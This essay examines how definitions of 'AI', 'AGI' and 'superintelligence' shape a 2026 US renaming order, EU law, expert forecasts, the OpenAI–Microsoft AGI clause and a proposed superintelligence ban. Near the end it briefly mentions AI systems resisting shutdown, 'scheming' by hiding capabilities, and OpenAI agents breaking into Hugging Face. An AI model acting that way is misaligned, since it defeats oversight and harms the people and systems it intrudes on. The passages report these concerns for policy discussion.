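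"Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, but it can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. McCarthy used it in the second sense when he chose the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a proposal to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

The order itself gives a different reason, which is that frontier systems now go far beyond imitating or automating particular human abilities and help people achieve what was previously impossible in science, medicine and other fields. A White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. The Dartmouth proposal gives this some support, since it conjectured that a machine could be made to "simulate" every feature of intelligence.

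The order also claims that the technology far exceeds what people envisioned when they first used the term "artificial intelligence", which is harder to defend. The Dartmouth proposal aimed for machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Today's systems do much of this, but not far more than McCarthy and his colleagues hoped for. The proposal was wrong mainly about the timing, since it said ten people could make significant progress in one summer.

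Even if the order is right about frontier systems, its reasons support renaming only those systems. Nobody in the administration has argued that simpler systems, such as spam filters, also open up new forms of creativity.

The White House has also been open about wanting a name that promotes the technology. Its spokesperson Liz Huston told Newsweek that the government should use one that "reflects the full promise and opportunities of this technology". Companies choose names for similar reasons. In October 2025, for example, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly renamed itself Superhuman, after an email app it had bought. Morris and colleagues had used Grammarly as an example of level 3 on their scale, two levels below "Superhuman".

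Technology executives signed a separate accord on the same day as the order, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump still preferred the new name in December, though he conceded that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and said "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### Objections and uneven use

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day with his own order, which tells state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government adopts. This is practical because state laws use the older term, and an agency that enforces a law has good reason to use its wording.

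Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected to the new name's breadth. In early December he guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it meant a frontier language model that was "close to" super intelligence or already past it. This restores the performance threshold that the order leaves out and would exclude the spam filter. But Lieu did not specify the threshold or who would decide that a model was close to it. Someone who believed Altman's claim that the singularity had arrived could accept Lieu's rule and still call the leading models of 2026 SI.

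Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, objects to both names in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), which appeared the day before the order and responded to Trump's speech at the United Nations. Sinha argues that words borrowed from the mind distort how people understand computers, which leads to bad regulation. Marvin Minsky, one of McCarthy's co-authors on the Dartmouth proposal, called "intelligence" a suitcase word because people pack so many abilities into it, such as reasoning, learning and self-awareness. If the word covers that much, adding "super" does not tell anyone which of those abilities a system has.

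Sinha's main example is "hallucination", the usual word for a language model's false statements. Someone who is hallucinating usually perceives the world correctly but has temporarily stopped doing so. A language model produces true and false statements by the same process of predicting likely words, so Sinha thinks the term wrongly implies that the model normally perceives the truth. Sinha also concludes that language models have no concept of truth, but this does not follow, because people use the same memory whether they recall a date correctly or incorrectly, and they still have a concept of truth.

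Dropping "Super Intelligence" would not satisfy Sinha, because the legal definition of AI uses a metaphor of the same kind, "perceive", for what a machine does with its input. Babbage apologised for such language in 1837 and explained what he meant by "the engine knows". Congress did not explain what it meant by "perceive", so a court would have to decide whether a spam filter perceives an email.

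Giella finds that executive branch officials have mostly complied, but that some departments use both names. The State Department calls Pax Silica, an agreement to strengthen the AI supply chain, its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 listed projects have "AI" in their descriptions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, has posted a notice that it is working to use the new term in its communications.

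Some of this mixture is probably harmless and may not break the rules. Agencies can leave old documents unchanged, and the Energy Department told its staff in October that they did not have to update content it had already published.

The mixture is more of a problem for organisations that deal with the government. Dickey warns that they will have to keep track of both terms, which may mean the same thing in one document and different things in another. For example, an agency might ask a supplier whether its accounting software contains any SI. If the software uses a simple learned model to flag unusual invoices, the answer is yes by the order's definition, but a supplier who takes the term in its ordinary sense would honestly answer no. The same question about AI would be much less likely to mislead anyone.

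### A chess champion outside European law

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, also sets no performance threshold for what counts as AI. To qualify, a system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which systems qualify. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they distinguish AI from ordinary software in more detail than the American statute does.

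One excluded category is basic data processing, in which software follows fixed instructions that people wrote, without learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission's examples include an ordinary spreadsheet and a database that lists everyone who bought a certain product last month. A pocket calculator also fits this description.

The guidelines also exclude systems based on classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when the exact one would take too long to find. Their example is a chess program that uses minimax, the method Deep Blue used to choose its moves. People write the formula that such a program uses to score positions, so it does not need to learn from data. The Commission therefore does not count it as an AI system, even if it plays better than any human.

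A spam filter that learns meets the European definition of AI. The guidelines use one as an example of a system that learns from messages people have labelled. Such a filter counts as AI even if it is mediocre, while a chess program that could easily beat Magnus Carlsen may not.

A system's legal status has little to do with its strength, as the chess program Stockfish shows. In early 2020 it scored positions with formulas that people had written, and it was already far stronger than any human. Later that year its developers added a small neural network that had learned from millions of positions. Under the guidelines, the earlier version would probably be ordinary software and the later one an AI system. Even this boundary is blurred, because the developers had long tuned the numbers in their formulas by having versions of the program play each other, which is a way of learning from data.

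The guidelines also seem inconsistent. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, though these combined rules that programmers had obtained from doctors. The Commission's reason is that such systems draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded in them. But a minimax program also combines encoded knowledge, about what makes a good position, to conclude which move to play.

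Lawmakers still have a good reason to consider how a system works. An engineer can read a formula that someone wrote and see why the program produced its result, whereas a trained network may surprise even its makers. Regulators may therefore want more testing and documentation for the network. But harm also depends on what people use a system for. A fixed formula that wrongly cuts off thousands of people's benefits does as much damage as a learned one, but the people it harmed might have to rely on laws other than the AI Act.

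## How the definition changes forecasts, contracts and proposed bans

Definitions also matter outside the AI Act. The wording of a survey question has moved experts' forecasts by almost 70 years. Until April 2026, how long OpenAI had to share its revenue with Microsoft depended on what counted as AGI. Two American lawmakers now want prison sentences for people who build a superintelligence, so prosecutors may one day have to prove that a system qualifies as one.

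### Every task or every occupation

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. In autumn 2023 they asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

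| Combined forecast | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The researchers put the automation of every occupation 69 years after the date when machines can do every task, although the two dates should be close together. A baker's job consists of tasks such as mixing dough, watching the oven, ordering flour and serving customers. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of the baker's tasks, and it is hard to see what would be left of the job. A gap also appeared in 2022 and in the first survey of the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers in that first survey gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, or by about 2138, compared with 2061 for every task.

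Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers diverged, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious, which would be easy to test by asking some people about occupations without the examples. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or have thought about when employers would replace people, despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, but this probably explains little of the gap, since only a very long disruption would add 69 years.

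Even with one definition, the form of the question made a large difference. Half the researchers estimated the chance that machines would be able to do every task within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put the 50% date 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues gave both groups equal weight, so the combined date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

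Events have already tested one of the survey's more specific forecasts. The researchers expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium problems. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Even allowing for Alpöge's guidance, the forecast looks much too cautious. When the researchers named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, they also chose computing and mathematical jobs more often than any other kind, including healthcare and the arts.

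### What newer surveys ask

Other researchers have used less demanding definitions. One, from a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines can therefore fall short on almost a tenth of the tasks. The definition also specifies whom they must outperform, whereas "human workers" could mean average workers or the best ones.

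The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts from a panel polled in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost up to five times as much as the professional. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

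These dates are close to the earlier survey's 2047, but they don't show that expert opinion stood still for three years, because the questions were quite different. The newer definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, which makes it easier to meet, though it also requires machines to beat unusually good professionals. The new dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. By 2065, when the conditional forecast reaches 75%, it is 60%. Without the assumption, the 50% date therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

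The panel was also predicting its own opinion, because the question was when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but expects the AI effect to delay agreement should give a later date. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits the Institute with revising an earlier report on the panel after an error involving this kind of question. A footnote in the 2026 report defines AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A reader who sees only the footnote would think the panel had considered a much more capable machine.

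The same panel gave much earlier dates for a narrower ability, succeeding 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert expected an AI model to do this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups' median forecasts for the task length were between three and four hours. These forecasts could be checked sooner than the AGI ones. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so progress was running ahead of the panel's expectations.

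### From "superhuman coder" to "automated coder"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, also used a narrow milestone. Its "superhuman coder" could do the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. It would not have to diagnose patients or write good novels. In the scenario, it arrives in early 2027. The forecasters chose coding because such a machine could speed up AI research and so help to build its successors, as Good had predicted of an ultraintelligent machine.

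*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows how such forecasts changed. During 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates for AGI later. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again.

Their group also began to forecast a different milestone. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which reports slightly shorter timelines than before, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would keep even if this meant firing all its human software engineers. If a company's engineers could finish 100 projects a year without AI, and its AI could finish 120 without the engineers, the company would keep the AI and so would have an Automated Coder. But its best engineer might still do better work than the AI on the hardest projects, in which case the AI would not be a superhuman coder. Anyone comparing the 2025 and 2026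 dates has to allow for the change of milestone as well as for new evidence.

FutureSearch, which published a version of the same visualisation, compares several forecasters under a single definition of AGI: machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its writer admits that this definition is a stretch for some of the forecasters, so it is safer to look at how each person's forecast has changed than to compare dates between people.

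### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote a vague definition of AGI into a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

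OpenAI's charter definition, which Vallor criticised for its focus on economically valuable work, left plenty of room for dispute. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test the year before. Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors were entitled. Profits can be measured more precisely than intelligence, but they also depend on the market. A narrow system that designed one extremely valuable drug might pass the test, while a system that could do every job might fail it if competition from equally good systems kept prices low.

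In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, OpenAI announced terms that no longer depended on AGI (OpenAI, 2026).

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
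| Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusively |
| Microsoft may use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI may sell access for software developers through other cloud providers | Only after AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Yes |

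The panel addressed a conflict of interest. OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue once it reached AGI, so it had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. But the October announcement did not include the experts' names or the definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contract's definition had not changed, but they did not publish it.

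By then OpenAI was avoiding such terms in new deals. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that an undisclosed milestone could oblige Amazon to invest another $35 billion, and that some journalists had guessed it was AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

Under the April agreement, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. This seems right, since none of the terms OpenAI announced still depends on AGI.

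### What happened when OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the clause ended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), but he left readers to decide for themselves. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

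The statement had no effect on the agreement with Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, whose approval would have ended the revenue sharing.

The blog Tech Trenches (2026) compares the two dates and points out that OpenAI left its own test of economic work out of the launch materials. The omission matters because the charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. The timing is more ambiguous. Once the clause was gone, OpenAI could use the word without consequences. But OpenAI stood to gain from a successful declaration while the clause was in force, so a company that cared only about money might have made one earlier, or might have held back because it expected the panel to refuse.

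### Which systems a ban would cover

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Good's definition. This suits a petition because the signatories have to agree on a goal without having to enforce it.

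Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on the same day that OpenAI released Astra. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower threshold. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

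The wording had become stricter by the time Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the main definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), shortens this to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, which, read literally, could include a pocket calculator.

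A regulator might test a model on 100 cognitive tasks, from translating contracts to diagnosing engine faults, and find that it does better than the average adult on 90 and better than the best person on 35.

| Definition | If "human" means the average adult | If "human" means the best person |
|---|---|---|
| September summary: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Superintelligence | Arguably superintelligence |
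| Bill as introduced: beats humans in most domains or tasks | Superintelligence | Not superintelligence |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*: significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks | The definition rules out this reading | Not superintelligence |

The leading models of 2026 might well produce results like these, in which case the bill could ban products that people already use, depending on how a court understood "human". A different choice of 100 tasks could also change whether the bill covered them. The terms are unsettled too. BillTrack50 summarises a 2025 Senate bill that uses "AGI" for systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, which is close to how Sanders and Casar first defined superintelligence. Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

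The definition in the *Statement* is much less likely to cover existing products, but a regulator can't test a system on essentially all cognitive tasks until someone has built it. People who want a ban because they fear losing control of a superintelligence would consider that too late.

The bill partly avoids this problem with a separate, temporary pause. According to Stan, the pause would cover systems whose training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, and it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts with a common rule of thumb, multiplying six by the number of adjustable values in the model and by the number of word fragments it learns from. For a model with 100 billion values, the estimate is 9 × 10^24 with 15 trillion fragments, just under the limit, and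 1.02 × 10^25 with 17 trillion, just over it.

This is a far clearer line than "most domains or tasks", but it measures the computation used in training, not what the system can do. With better methods, a company could get the same abilities from fewer operations. Tools added after training also affect what a system can do. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar situations, with the standard set of tools and 99.9% with a more elaborate one, although the model's training was the same. Lawmakers also disagree on the number. Congress Docket summarises another Senate bill, which would require developers to submit advanced systems for government testing but sets the limit at 10^26 operations. A system trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be subject to the pause but not to the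 testing.

The part of the ban about disempowering humanity is closer to what its supporters fear, but a regulator can't test for it by letting a system try. The regulator could instead test for abilities that would contribute to it, such as resisting shutdown or breaking into computers, which Sanders and Casar want the new department to watch for. A system might also hide what it can do, which the testing bill calls "scheming behavior". Turing's imaginary machine did something similar when it gave the wrong answer to a sum.

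So a regulator could tell when a company crosses the computing limit, but often not when a system becomes a superintelligence. The bill allows up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that does not give people fair warning of what it forbids, although they do gradually clarify vague terms, such as "reckless driving", through individual cases. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes Sanders's reply to those who think the danger exaggerated: "I would rather be safe than sorry". That is a reason to choose a low threshold, but it does not justify leaving the threshold unclear.

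Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027. The new version could specify what AI is to be compared with and on which tasks.

### Define the term first, or do without it

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that nobody can properly judge a claim that AGI has arrived, or a law or contract that depends on it, until the people involved have settled what "AGI" means. It proposes asking, before a definition is used, who wrote it, who gains if a system meets it, who decides whether a system does, whether outsiders can check, and who can change the definition later.

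The paper applies this to the claim that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds only under definitions based on performance. The claim does not hold under definitions based on levels of ability, a psychological profile or how efficiently a system learns. It can't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing workers. As the paper acknowledges, one person chose and scored all the definitions, so someone else might score some of them differently.

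The reaction to Astra supports the argument. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied that he had given "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped develop one definition and then turned to ten requirements from a bet, some of which seem closer to superintelligence. If both had committed to the same definition a year earlier, they would have had less to argue about.

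The paper also describes an opposing view that we should refuse to give a yes-or-no verdict about AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes a practical version of this position by recommending watching for specific dangerous abilities instead. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether criminals could use it to break into hospitals' computers, and that does not depend on whether the model can also write good poetry.

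Astra's release is good evidence for this approach. OpenAI called the model a possible AGI and also found that it had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release for more safety tests after realising the model might reach this level. OpenAI also restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's remark about AGI did not affect who could use the model or what they could do with it.

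Supporters of a general ban can fairly point out that a list of specific abilities can leave out a danger nobody has thought of, or one that arises only when a system combines several abilities that are harmless separately. Someone also has to set a specific threshold and decide when a model has reached it, and for Astra that was OpenAI. The Next Web notes that participation in the US government's review was voluntary, that European regulators do not approve models before release, and that OpenAI had been rewriting its safety rules since its agents broke into Hugging Face. The questions of who writes a definition, who gains from it and who can change it therefore apply to "critical" as much as to "AGI".
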